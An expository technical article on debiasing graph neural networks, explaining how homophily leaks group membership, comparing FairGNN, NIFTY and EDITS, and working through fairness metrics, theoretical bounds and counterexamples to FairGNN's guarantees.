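# FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS: removing sensitive information from graph neural network representations

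## Graphs of people and how group bias enters a graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as social network users connected by friendships. To classify a person, it uses that person's record and the records of their neighbours in the graph. The neighbours' records usually make predictions more accurate, but they also let race, gender, age or region influence the predictions. This happens because people tend to have links with others of their own group, so their neighbours reveal a good deal about which group they belong to.

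FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS are methods for removing such group information, and they are the most common baselines in later debiasing work. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, proposed FairGNN, which trains the network against a second model trained to predict the group. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, proposed NIFTY, which trains the network to keep a person's representation the same when their recorded group is flipped. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *EDITS*, altered the data before training instead of changing the network.

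### Message passing on a graph of six people

Two matrices describe an attributed graph whose nodes are people. The feature matrix X has a row for each person and a column for each recorded fact, such as income or hobbies. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each person, with a 1 where two people are linked and a 0 elsewhere. In node classification, each person also has a label y, such as whether they repaid a loan. The model trains on the people whose labels are known and predicts the labels of the rest. The sensitive attribute s is a recorded group membership that the predictions should not depend on. In most of this work, s is either 0 or 1.

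GNNs work by message passing. Each person v starts with a vector h, their row of X. In every layer the model gathers the vectors of v's neighbours and combines them with v's own:

a_v(k) = AGGREGATE({h_u(k−1) : u is a neighbour of v})

h_v(k) = COMBINE(h_v(k−1), a_v(k))

Here k is the layer number. After two layers, a person's vector depends on friends of friends. The last layer outputs the person's representation, or embedding, which a simple classifier turns into a predicted label ŷ. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the simplest common GNN, takes a weighted average of the vectors of a person and their neighbours, multiplies it by a learned matrix and applies a nonlinear function.

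The averaging matters for bias, as a very small graph can show. Persons 1, 2 and 3 belong to group A, and persons 4, 5 and 6 belong to group B. Everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and one link, between 3 and 4, connects the two groups. Six of the seven links stay within a group, a tendency called homophily. Each person has a single feature, and one step replaces it with the plain average over that person and their neighbours.

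| Person | Group | Before | Average | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | (5 + 1 + 6) / 3 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 1 | (1 + 5 + 6) / 3 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 6 | (6 + 5 + 1 + 4) / 4 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 4 | (4 + 6 + 2 + 0) / 4 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 2 | (2 + 4 + 0) / 3 | 2 |
| 6 | B | 0 | (0 + 4 + 2) / 3 | 2 |

Before the averaging step, the groups overlap. Person 2 is below two members of group B, and no cut-off sorts all six people correctly. After the step, any cut-off between 3 and 4 does. The group means move slightly closer together, from 2 apart to about 1.7, but the spread within each group shrinks much more. Averaging therefore moves the groups apart relative to their spread, with the distance between the means growing from about 1 to 5 within-group standard deviations.

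*FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which averaging increases group information, for random graphs and normally distributed features with equal covariance in both groups. One averaging step multiplies the distance between the group means by a factor r below 1, which approaches 1 as homophily rises. Averaging over ζ people also cuts the variance roughly ζ-fold. The paper's measure of group information rises if r² × ζ is greater than 1. In the six-person graph, r is 5/6 and every average covers at least three people, so the product is at least about 2.1. If everyone in that graph knew everyone else, all six averages would be 3, so r would be 0 and the feature would contain no information about the group.

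Homophily varies a lot between real graphs. In the sample that Dai and Wang drew from Pokec, a Slovak social network, 842,961 of 882,765 links (95%) join users from the same region. With groups of these sizes, about 54% would do so if links formed regardless of region. In their graph of NBA basketball players, grouped as American or overseas, 73% of links join players from the same group, compared with 61% expected by chance.

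### Measuring the gap between groups

The two usual measures compare predictions for the two groups on test data. The statistical parity gap is the absolute difference between their rates of positive predictions:

ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true label is positive, in other words the difference between the groups' true positive rates:

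ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

Suppose a bank's model scores ten applicants, five from each group, and two in each group would repay. In group 0, the model approves both applicants who would repay and one of the other three. In group 1, it approves only one applicant, who would repay. Then ΔSP is |3/5 − 1/5| = 0.4 and ΔEO is |2/2 − 1/2| = 0.5. Papers usually report these values in percentage points, as 40 and 50.

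Closing one gap does not always close the other. If the bank also approves two applicants from group 1 who will not repay, both groups have an approval rate of 3/5 and ΔSP drops to 0, but applicants from group 1 who will repay are still half as likely to be approved as applicants from group 0 who will repay. A model that makes no errors has a ΔEO of 0, but its ΔSP equals the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels.

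Both measures are computed from decisions made with a cut-off, so they are sensitive to the loss of spread in the six-person graph. With a cut-off of 3.5, two of the three people in group A and one of the three in group B pass before averaging, so ΔSP is 0.33. After averaging, everyone in A and no one in B passes, so ΔSP is 1. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) instead bounds the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The bound grows with the distance between the group means of the representations and with the spread within the groups. Both fell in the example while ΔSP tripled, so a low bound on the gap in average probabilities does not guarantee a small gap in decisions.

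### Recorded attributes, proxies and links

Group membership can affect a prediction directly if the recorded attribute s is one of the columns of X, and deleting that column removes this direct effect. Agarwal and colleagues tested for the effect in an ordinary GCN with data from a German bank, by flipping each client's recorded gender and leaving everything else unchanged. The predicted credit risk changed for 21% of the test clients. When they flipped the age band in data on credit-card holders, the prediction changed for only 2%.

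It does not remove proxies, the other features from which a model can infer s. For example, a Pokec user's education or hobbies may help predict their region. Dai and Wang trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses features but not edges, to predict the region, and it reached an AUC of 0.69. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so random guessing would give 0.5. A GCN, which also uses the edges, reached 0.80.

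Group bias can enter through links, a route specific to graphs. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes how repeated aggregation can reinforce the correlation between links and s, even when s is not among the input features. Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *BeMap*, using Pokec-z, one of Dai and Wang's two Pokec samples. They trained an MLP and a GCN of the same size to predict the label without region as an input, froze the first layer of each, and trained a new classifier to predict the region from that layer's output. The classifier assigned every user to the larger region when it was given the MLP's output, but with the GCN's output it did much better on users whose neighbours came mostly from the smaller region.

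The AUC of 0.69 shows that the features contain a weak signal about region, so Lin and colleagues go a little far in concluding that the MLP's representations have little correlation with it. When one group is larger, a classifier with a weak signal can still put everyone on the same side of the 50% threshold. The contrast with the GCN still holds.

Dai and Wang observed the effect on predictions in an experiment they ran before designing FairGNN. They trained both kinds of model five times on each of three datasets. The figures are averages, in per cent.

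| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | MLP | 65.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | MLP | 63.1 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| NBA | MLP | 63.6 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| NBA | GCN | 71.2 | 7.9 | 17.8 |

On both Pokec graphs, ΔSP is 2.5 to 3 times as large for the GCN as for the MLP. An MLP with extra inputs computed from random walks over the graph fell between the two on Pokec-z, with a ΔSP of 6.9. On NBA, where the test set has only about 200 players, the increase in ΔSP from the MLP to the GCN is barely larger than the variation between runs (1.5 points for the MLP, 1.3 for the GCN), though ΔEO nearly triples.

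The GCN is also five to eight points more accurate, which alone may increase ΔSP if the positive label is more common in one region. ΔEO is less affected by this difference in label rates because it compares only people who have the positive label, and it rises on all three datasets.

Dong and colleagues separated the effects of features and links more cleanly, using two artificial graphs. Each has 1,000 people, half men and half women, with two numerical features per person. In the first graph, the bias is in the features: women's values come from a normal distribution centred on −1.5 and men's from one centred on 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The links are random. Every pair has a 0.2% chance of one, so people have about two neighbours on average, who are as likely to be women as men. The two distributions were closer together after a GCN's propagation step. If that step simply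 averages each person's values with their neighbours', the neighbours' values cancel out in expectation. A person with two neighbours then keeps a third of their group's offset, and the distance between the group means shrinks from 3 to about 1. Links unrelated to gender can therefore reduce bias in the features.

The second graph has unbiased features and biased edges. Men's and women's feature values come from the same distribution, centred on 0. Dong and colleagues ranked everyone by the sum of their two features, then put the top-ranking men in one tight community, the bottom-ranking women in another, and everyone else in a looser third, which had very few links to the other two. After propagation, the men's and women's distributions differed. The links followed feature values as well as gender, connecting men with high values to each other and women with low values to each other. If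 the communities had followed gender alone, both groups' averages would have stayed near 0. The experiment shows that edges can create a group difference that was absent from the features, provided the edges line up with both the feature values and the group.

Homophily can amplify even a faint trace of the group in the features. In synthetic experiments, *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) found that GNNs built on the assumption that neighbours are similar amplified bias from features only weakly correlated with s. Because proxy features and links both contribute to bias, correcting only one of them may not remove it. Graph structure may also introduce bias in ways other than homophily. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026), a study of link prediction, observes that researchers still examine structural bias mainly through homophily.

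### The usual datasets

Most comparisons of FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS draw on the same six graphs. Dai and Wang assembled the first three in the table, and Agarwal and colleagues assembled the other three.

| Dataset | Nodes | Sensitive attribute | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | Region | Working field |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | Region | Working field |
| NBA | 403 | Nationality (US or overseas) | Salary above the median |
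| German credit | 1,000 | Gender | Good or bad credit risk |
| Bail, or Recidivism | 18,876 | Race (Black or White) | Bail or no bail |
| Credit defaulter | 30,000 | Age (up to 25, or over 25) | Default on a card payment |

The links in Pokec and NBA record relationships on social networks, while those in German credit, Bail and Credit defaulter join people with similar records. Dong and colleagues dropped Pokec users with incomplete profiles, which left 7,659 people in Pokec-z and 6,185 in Pokec-n, so two papers that report results on Pokec-z may have used graphs that differ almost ninefold in size.

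### Forerunners, and where each method intervenes

Two papers from 2019 had already tried to remove group information from graph embeddings used for recommendation. *Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) changed the random walks from which the embedding method node2vec learns its vectors. An ordinary walk moves to any neighbour with equal probability. Fairwalk first picks one of the groups present among the neighbours, with equal probability, and then picks a neighbour from that group. From a man with nine male friends and one female friend, the walk goes to the woman half the time instead of one time in ten. On Instagram data from London and Los Angeles, Rahman and colleagues found that friendship recommendations became more even across pairings of gender and of race.

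In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) trained a filter for each sensitive attribute against a discriminator that tries to recover the attribute from the filtered vector. A user could then ask the system to ignore gender alone, or gender and age together. Dai and Wang objected that both methods need every node's sensitive attribute during training, and that this information is available in few real networks. In their own Pokec experiments, they assumed it was known for 200 users.

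FairGNN applies the adversarial approach to node classification. During training, it acts on the final representation h and penalizes the covariance between the predictions and group membership, which it estimates for people who have not disclosed theirs. NIFTY also acts during training. It adds a loss term that pulls together the representations of a person and of a copy with s flipped, and it rescales the network's weights to limit how much a change in the input can change the output. Flipping s changes only the recorded attribute, not the person's proxies or links. EDITS acts before training. It reweights or removes columns of X and adds and deletes edges in A to produce a new graph on which anyone can train any GNN.

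## What it means to remove sensitive information from a representation

FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS all aim to remove group information, but each uses a different test of whether that information is gone. A model can pass one of these tests perfectly and still give the two groups very different predictions.

### Four definitions

The strictest definition is statistical independence. A representation z is independent of the sensitive attribute s if z has the same distribution in both groups:

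P(z | s = 0) = P(z | s = 1)

A representation z contains no information about a sensitive attribute s when their mutual information, I(z; s), is zero. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about s. With two groups of equal size, its maximum is 1 bit, which occurs when z determines s.

The three methods work with conditions that are easier to train for:

- Adversary failure (FairGNN): a particular model, trained to guess s from z, does no better than chance.
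- Flip invariance (NIFTY): flipping a person's recorded s, with everything else unchanged, leaves their z unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues write this as ENC(u) = ENC(ũˢ), where ENC is the encoder, the part of the network that computes z, and ũˢ is person u with s flipped.
- Matched features (EDITS): each column of X has the same distribution in both groups, before and after averaging over the graph. This condition concerns the input data, and it covers one column at a time.

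Agarwal and colleagues say that representations should be "independent" of the sensitive attribute, which can be misleading because their definition requires only that a representation stay the same when that attribute is flipped.

### A feature that copies the group

Suppose a lender records each applicant's group s and neighbourhood x, both coded 0 or 1, and x equals s for 90% of the people in each group. A model that ignores s approves everyone with x = 1. Flipping the recorded s changes no decision, so the flip rate is 0. But the model approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, so ΔSP, the difference in approval rates, is 0.8.

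A lender can achieve flip invariance by deleting the s column, but this leaves proxies such as x in place. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it because of such proxies. The classic example of a proxy comes from redlining, in which lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

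Independence does not imply flip invariance either. Suppose test scores in group 1 are 10 points lower than in group 0, and the two distributions are otherwise identical. An encoder that adds 10 points to every score in group 1 produces a z with the same distribution in both groups, so z is independent of s. Yet flipping someone's recorded group changes their z by 10 points. The two goals can therefore conflict, because this encoder uses s to correct the scores and flip invariance rules that out. Without s, an encoder would usually have to discard much of the information in the scores to reach independence.

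### Two features that reveal the group only together

A second example meets all three of the easier conditions but fails independence completely. Each person's representation z is a pair of yes/no features, and each feature on its own is equally likely to be yes or no in both groups. The two features always match in group 0 and always differ in group 1.

Each of the two features has the same distribution in both groups, and this remains true after averaging over neighbours if the groups have the same pattern of links. Flipping s changes nothing because s is not an input. A logistic regression trained to predict s also fails, because it only adds up weighted features and each feature has the same average in both groups. It learns weights of zero and, if the groups are equal in size, predicts 50% for everyone. But checking whether the two features match identifies the group with certainty.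 A classifier that approves exactly the people whose features match has a ΔSP of 1, and a network with a single hidden layer can learn that rule.

Dong and colleagues expect that reducing bias in the feature distributions before and after propagation will tend to make the learned representations indistinguishable between groups. That may often be true in practice, but the example shows that matching the groups' feature distributions one column at a time cannot guarantee it.

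The table compares the three examples. The last column applies the matching condition to the coordinates of z.

| Example | Independence | Logistic regression fails to guess s | Flip invariance | Each coordinate matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied neighbourhood | No | No | Yes | No |
| Scores corrected by group | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two features that match or differ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

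If z is independent of the sensitive attribute, every adversary fails and every coordinate of z has the same distribution in both groups. The columns of X can still differ between the groups, because a network can discard a biased column. None of the three easier conditions implies independence, and the failure of a single adversary does not even imply that the coordinates match. For example, a logistic regression fails when the groups have the same average but different spreads.

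### From independence to parity

Independence is attractive because it guarantees statistical parity for every classifier built on z. Let c(z) be the probability that a classifier gives a positive prediction to someone with representation z. For a z with finitely many values, the rate of positive predictions in group a is

P(ŷ = 1 | s = a) = Σ c(z) P(z | s = a)

where the sum runs over all values of z. If z is independent of s, the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so ΔSP is 0. For continuous z, an integral replaces the sum.

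This is a case of the data-processing inequality, I(ŷ; s) ≤ I(z; s). A prediction ŷ computed from z alone cannot contain more information about s than z does. If z contains no information about s, neither does ŷ, and *InfoFair* (2021) notes that zero mutual information between ŷ and s is equivalent to parity. The proof requires that the classifier use only the person's own z, so it does not cover a classifier that also uses s or the representations of neighbours.

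*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a setting in which a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank trains its own model on the result, and a public authority supervises. If the cleaned data were independent of the sensitive attribute s, the authority would not need to inspect the bank's model for statistical parity.

A classifier on z can meet parity even when z is not independent of s. Suppose z has two coordinates, s itself and a coin flip. A classifier that uses only the coin flip has a ΔSP of 0, while one that uses only s has a ΔSP of 1. Even a classifier that meets parity may be using group information. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalize it through another, so the effects cancel out in the approval rates. A low reported ΔSP is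 therefore evidence about the trained classifier, but only weak evidence about z. Independence would follow only if every possible classifier on z had a ΔSP of 0.

### How much a small leak allows

In practice z is rarely exactly independent of s, so the size of the remaining leak matters. McNamara and colleagues proved that the largest ΔSP any classifier on z can have is

max ΔSP = 1 − 2 × BER

where BER, the balanced error rate, is the average of the error rates in the two groups for the best possible adversary. The reason is that any classifier with a gap can serve as an adversary: guess that the people it approves belong to the group with the higher approval rate. In the neighbourhood example, the best adversary is wrong for 10% of each group, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, exactly the ΔSP of the lender's model. An adversary that is wrong 40% of the time still leaves room for a ΔSP of 0.2.

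McNamara and colleagues also derived a bound from the uncertainty about s that remains once z is known. For two groups of equal size, it implies that 0.1 bits of mutual information allow a ΔSP of up to 0.37 and 0.01 bits allow up to 0.12, so a tenfold reduction in information reduces the permitted gap only about threefold. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) later proved a similar bound directly for mutual information. The data-processing inequality alone does not provide such a bound, because it limits the information about s in the prediction but does not determine how large a ΔSP that information permits.

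These bounds depend on the best possible adversary or the true mutual information, and a trained adversary gives neither. Its loss gives only a lower bound:

I(z; s) ≥ H(s) − (the adversary's average cross-entropy loss)

H(s) is the uncertainty about the sensitive attribute s before seeing the representation z, and the cross-entropy loss measures how poorly the adversary predicts s from z. A high loss may mean that z contains little information about s, or that this adversary could not find it. Adversarial training raises the loss, which reduces a lower bound on the information z contains about s, but guaranteeing that little information remains would require an upper bound.

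Gupta and colleagues found that this matters in practice when they tested several methods, none of them for graphs, on census and patient records. For some adversarially trained representations, a classifier trained directly on z could not predict s. After the researchers rescaled each coordinate in the standard way, a model no more complex than the original adversary could predict s easily. Some of these representations led to a larger ΔSP than a network trained without any fairness constraint.

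### The cost of parity in errors

Parity can also conflict with accuracy. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if ΔSP is 0, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The proof is short. In group a, let p_a be the base rate, q_a the rate of positive predictions and e_a the error rate. Every error changes the number of positives by at most one, so |p_a − q_a| ≤ e_a. Under parity, q_0 and q_1 have the same value q, and therefore

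|p_0 − p_1| ≤ |p_0 − q| + |q − p_1| ≤ e_0 + e_1

For example, suppose 60% of one group would repay a loan and 20% of the other. A bank that approves 40% of each group must make errors on at least 20% of each. If it approves 60% of each, it may make no errors in the first group, but it makes errors on at least 40% of the second. The two error rates add up to at least 40% in both cases, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. If the bank lets the approval rates differ by ΔSP, the minimum sum drops to |p_0 − p_1| − ΔSP, where p_0 and p_1 are the two groups' repayment rates.

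Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in one group. If the second group is only a tenth of applicants and has all the errors, an overall error rate of 4% means the bank is wrong about 40% of that group.

Zhao and Gordon ran an experiment on US census records, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had incomes of at least $50,000. They trained an ordinary network to predict whether a person's income reached that level, then added an adversary that guessed gender and gave the adversary's loss increasing weight.

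| Weight of adversary | Overall error | Sum of both groups' errors | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theorem, as they say, but are a weak test of it. Exact parity would require the two error rates to add up to at least 19.7%, and the ordinary network's already added up to 27.5%, so the theorem did not force any loss of accuracy. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced ΔSP by only 0.4, which suggests that most of the extra loss came from the training procedure and not from parity itself.

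The same reasoning applies to graphs. Dai and Wang's GCN misclassified about 30% of Pokec users. If both regions have roughly that error rate, their error rates add up to about 60%, and the theorem would force a loss only if the base rates differed by more than 60 percentage points. A debiased GNN that loses almost no accuracy on Pokec does not contradict the theorem.

### Parity and equal opportunity

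Equal opportunity does not conflict with accuracy in this way, because a perfect classifier always satisfies it. A perfect classifier does violate statistical parity whenever base rates differ, and in the census data its ΔSP would be 19.7 points.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examine a stricter relative of equal opportunity. Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) to be the same in the two groups. Each group's rate of positive predictions is then q_a = p_a × TPR + (1 − p_a) × FPR. Setting q_0 equal to q_1 gives

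(p_0 − p_1) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

So a classifier can satisfy both parity and equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or if it approves people with positive and negative labels at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

The worked example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. One third of experienced workers and one tenth of young workers repay on time. The table shows three possible classifiers. Where the groups differ, the figure for experienced workers comes first.

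| Classifier | TPR | FPR | Share preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 43% and 34% |
| C | 70% | 10% and 26% | 30% |

Classifier A meets every criterion but has no predictive value. Classifier B satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity. Classifier C has a ΔSP and ΔEO of 0, so a paper that reports only those two metrics would give it a perfect fairness score. Yet young workers who will not repay are about two and a half times as likely to be approved by C as experienced workers who will not repay.

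### Whether parity is worth wanting

Hardt and colleagues object that parity rules out the perfect classifier when base rates differ between groups, and that it lets a bank choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates are equal. A bank could do this without bad intent if it has little training data for one group. Hardt's blog post *approaching fairness* (2016) gives the example of a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to wealthy white people and to poorer Black people who are unlikely to visit.

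Both objections apply to independence too. Independence implies parity, so it rules out the perfect classifier. And z can have the same distribution in both groups while predicting the label well in one and not at all in the other.

The main reply is that the recorded labels may be biased. *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) cites a program that St George's Hospital medical school developed around 1980 to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's, and it reproduced the panel's bias against women and racial minorities. A program that copied such a panel perfectly would have a ΔEO of 0, because ΔEO counts the panel's decisions as correct. ΔSP would still show the difference in interview rates, because it does not use labels.

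This reply is strongest when the labels are past human decisions and weaker when they record events, such as whether someone repaid a loan. Foulds and Pan argue that past discrimination can affect those events too. Sometimes part of the population has no labels. Bargh and colleagues give the example of Dutch authorities that use profiles to select people for investigation, which leaves the true labels of everyone they don't investigate unknown. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for a comparison equivalent to parity in such cases.

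The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hardt accepts that parity is reasonable for some applications, and Foulds and Pan accept that it is unsuitable where a legitimate factor explains the gap. In 1973, for instance, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to selective departments.

They differ more on what to do when the cause of a gap is unknown. Foulds and Pan would usually intervene if accuracy drops only slightly, because a mistaken intervention harms the advantaged group, which can better bear the harm. This reasoning relies on positive decisions benefiting the people who receive them, but a loan that the borrower cannot repay may harm the group that the intervention was meant to help.

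These arguments fit some of the benchmark graphs better than others. The label in Credit defaulter records an event, a missed card payment, so the objection from base rates has some force. NBA salaries result from teams' decisions, so any bias in pay would be part of the labels. In Pokec, the label is a person's field of work, and neither value is obviously the better outcome. A gap between regions therefore shows that predictions depend on region, but not that anyone is worse off.

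## FairGNN: training against an adversary that guesses the group

Dai and Wang built FairGNN for graphs in which few people have disclosed their group. In Pokec-z, they assumed that the region was known for 200 of the 67,797 users (0.3%) and that the working field, which is the label, was known for 500. They drew the two samples separately, so a user with a known region might not have a known label. In NBA, they assumed that nationality was known for 50 of the 403 players and the label for 100.

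Adversarial debiasing needs many people whose group is known. An adversary trained on only 200 examples can learn only a crude rule, so training the network to defeat it removes little information about the group. FairGNN therefore first estimates everyone else's group. This is feasible because of homophily, the tendency of connected users to be similar. For example, a user's friends usually live in the same region.

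### Four parts and one objective

The classifier is an ordinary GNN. It computes a representation h for each user and predicts ŷ = σ(h · w), where w is a learned vector and σ turns any number into a probability. Its loss, L_C, is the cross-entropy on the 500 labelled users.

The estimator is a separate GCN that predicts the sensitive attribute s. Its loss, L_E, is the cross-entropy on the 200 users with a known region. The resulting group assignment, ŝ, is the true region for those 200 users and an estimate for the other 67,597.

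The adversary f_A takes h and outputs the probability that ŝ = 1. It and the classifier play a game over a single quantity, which the adversary tries to raise and the classifier to lower:

V = E[log f_A(h) | ŝ = 1] + E[log(1 − f_A(h)) | ŝ = 0]

V is never positive, and it gets closer to 0 as the adversary's guesses improve. An adversary that always outputs 50% gives V = 2 log ½, about −1.39.

The last part is a covariance term, L_R = |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)|, which penalizes a linear association between the predictions and the estimated groups. The full objective is

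min over classifier and estimator, max over adversary: L_C + L_E + αL_R − βL_A

where α and β are weights. The minus sign is a trap for anyone implementing the method from the paper, which defines L_A as the quantity called V above. With that definition, the objective would train the adversary to guess wrongly and the classifier to help it guess correctly. The formula works only if L_A means the adversary's cross-entropy loss, which is −V, so that −βL_A equals βV. The same sign appears in the journal version by Dai and Wang, *Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information*.

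Training starts with the estimator alone. The algorithm then alternates between computing ŝ for everyone and updating the classifier, adversary and estimator together, until the losses converge. To make training more stable, the adversary's targets are the estimator's probabilities instead of hard group assignments. For example, a user with an estimated 0.7 probability of being in group 1 has a target of 0.7 instead of 1.

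Taken literally, the objective is also minimized over the estimator's parameters, but L_E measures the estimator's error on only 200 users. Training could therefore lower the covariance by changing the estimator's guesses for the other 67,597, without making any prediction fairer. An implementation can prevent this by treating the estimates as constants when it computes the covariance and adversarial terms.

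Dai and Wang's released code also needs group labels beyond the 200 known regions, which are used only in the training losses. It chooses the final epoch by ΔSP and ΔEO on a validation set, and computing those gaps requires the true group of every validation user. For NBA, that is about 100 players, twice as many as the 50 whose nationality the estimator learns from.

### What the optimum of the game guarantees

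Dai and Wang prove that the game reaches its optimum exactly when h has the same distribution in both estimated groups. The argument comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a model that learns to detect generated images.

Let p₁(h) and p₀(h) be the distributions of h among people with ŝ = 1 and ŝ = 0. For a fixed classifier, the adversary can choose its answer f separately at each value of h, so it maximizes

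p₁(h) log f + p₀(h) log(1 − f)

The derivative, p₁/f − p₀/(1 − f), is zero at

f*(h) = p₁(h) / (p₁(h) + p₀(h))

If a representation is three times as common in group 1 as in group 0, for example, the best answer is 75%. Now let m = (p₁ + p₀)/2 be the average of the two distributions. Then f* = ½ p₁/m and 1 − f* = ½ p₀/m, and substituting these into V gives

V = −log 4 + KL(p₁ ‖ m) + KL(p₀ ‖ m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. The classifier therefore minimizes V by making p₁ and p₀ equal, and the adversary can then do no better than predict 50% for everyone.

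This result assumes an adversary that can compute any function of h. In the experiments, the adversary was a linear classifier, the kind of model that failed to find the group in the earlier example, where two features match in one group and differ in the other. FairGNN can therefore defeat its adversary without equalizing the distributions.

The game is also only one part of the objective. Minimizing the classification loss favors a representation that predicts the label, which conflicts with hiding the group if the label is related to the group. The minimum of the full objective is then a compromise that depends on β, and the theorem does not cover it.

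### From estimated groups to real ones

Equal distributions across estimated groups would be of little use if they did not carry over to the real groups. Theorem 4.2 of the paper states that they do, and that statistical parity follows, under two premises:

- Conditional independence: among people of the same true group, the estimate and the representation are independent, so p(ŝ, h | s) = p(ŝ | s) p(h | s).
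- Informative estimate: the share of people who truly belong to group 1 differs between the two estimated groups. With q₁ = P(s = 1 | ŝ = 1) and q₀ = P(s = 1 | ŝ = 0), this means q₁ ≠ q₀.

Conditional independence means that each estimated group is simply a mixture of the two true groups. The distribution of h among people with ŝ = 1 is q₁ p(h | s = 1) + (1 − q₁) p(h | s = 0), and the same holds for ŝ = 0 with q₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

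p(h | ŝ = 1) − p(h | ŝ = 0) = (q₁ − q₀) × [p(h | s = 1) − p(h | s = 0)]

At the optimum of the game, the left side is zero for every h. Since q₁ − q₀ is not zero, the bracketed term must be zero, so h has the same distribution in both true groups. Predictions computed from h therefore satisfy parity.

The same equation also applies before training reaches the optimum. Predictions depend only on h, so the gap in positive predictions between the estimated groups equals |q₁ − q₀| times the real ΔSP. Suppose 80% of the people assigned to group 1 really belong to group 1, and so do 30% of those assigned to group 0. A remaining gap of 2 points between the estimated groups then means a gap of 4 points between the real ones. The theorem accepts any estimator that is better than random, but with a weak estimator, any remaining gap is larger than the one measured during training.

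Dai and Wang also prove that, under conditional independence, parity makes the covariance term zero. The proof does not show that zero covariance guarantees parity.

### Why separate networks do not give independence

Dai and Wang say that conditional independence is "generally true" because the estimator and the classifier share no parameters. But independence depends on whether the two outputs vary together from one person to the next, and they usually do when both networks read the same features and links, even if their parameters are separate.

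If a Pokec user's friends mostly live in the other region, the estimator is likely to get the user's region wrong because it averages over those friends. The classifier averages over them too, so its representation of the user is likely to resemble those of users in the other region. Among people who truly live in the same region, ŝ and h will therefore tend to be correlated.

A small example shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Let a and b be two independent yes/no features, each true for half of people, such as living in a certain district and speaking a certain language at home. A person belongs to group 1 exactly when both are true, so s = a AND b. The estimator outputs a. The classifier, which shares no parameters with the estimator, uses b as both its representation and its prediction.

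| a | b | True group s | Estimate ŝ = a | Representation h = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half the people in each estimated group have h = 1, so the distributions of h are identical. The game is therefore at its global optimum, and even an adversary of unlimited power can do no better than answer 50%. The covariance between ŝ and ŷ is also zero. The estimate is informative, since q₁ is ½ and q₀ is 0. Its AUC is 0.83, slightly better than the 0.80 of FairGNN's real estimator on Pokec-z.

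Yet everyone in group 1 gets a positive prediction, compared with one in three people in group 0, so ΔSP is 2/3. An adversary trained on the true groups would have detected the problem. It would guess group 1 whenever h = 1, making no errors in group 1 and misclassifying a third of group 0. Its balanced error rate would be 1/6, and the formula of McNamara and colleagues gives the same gap, 1 − 2 × 1/6 = 2/3.

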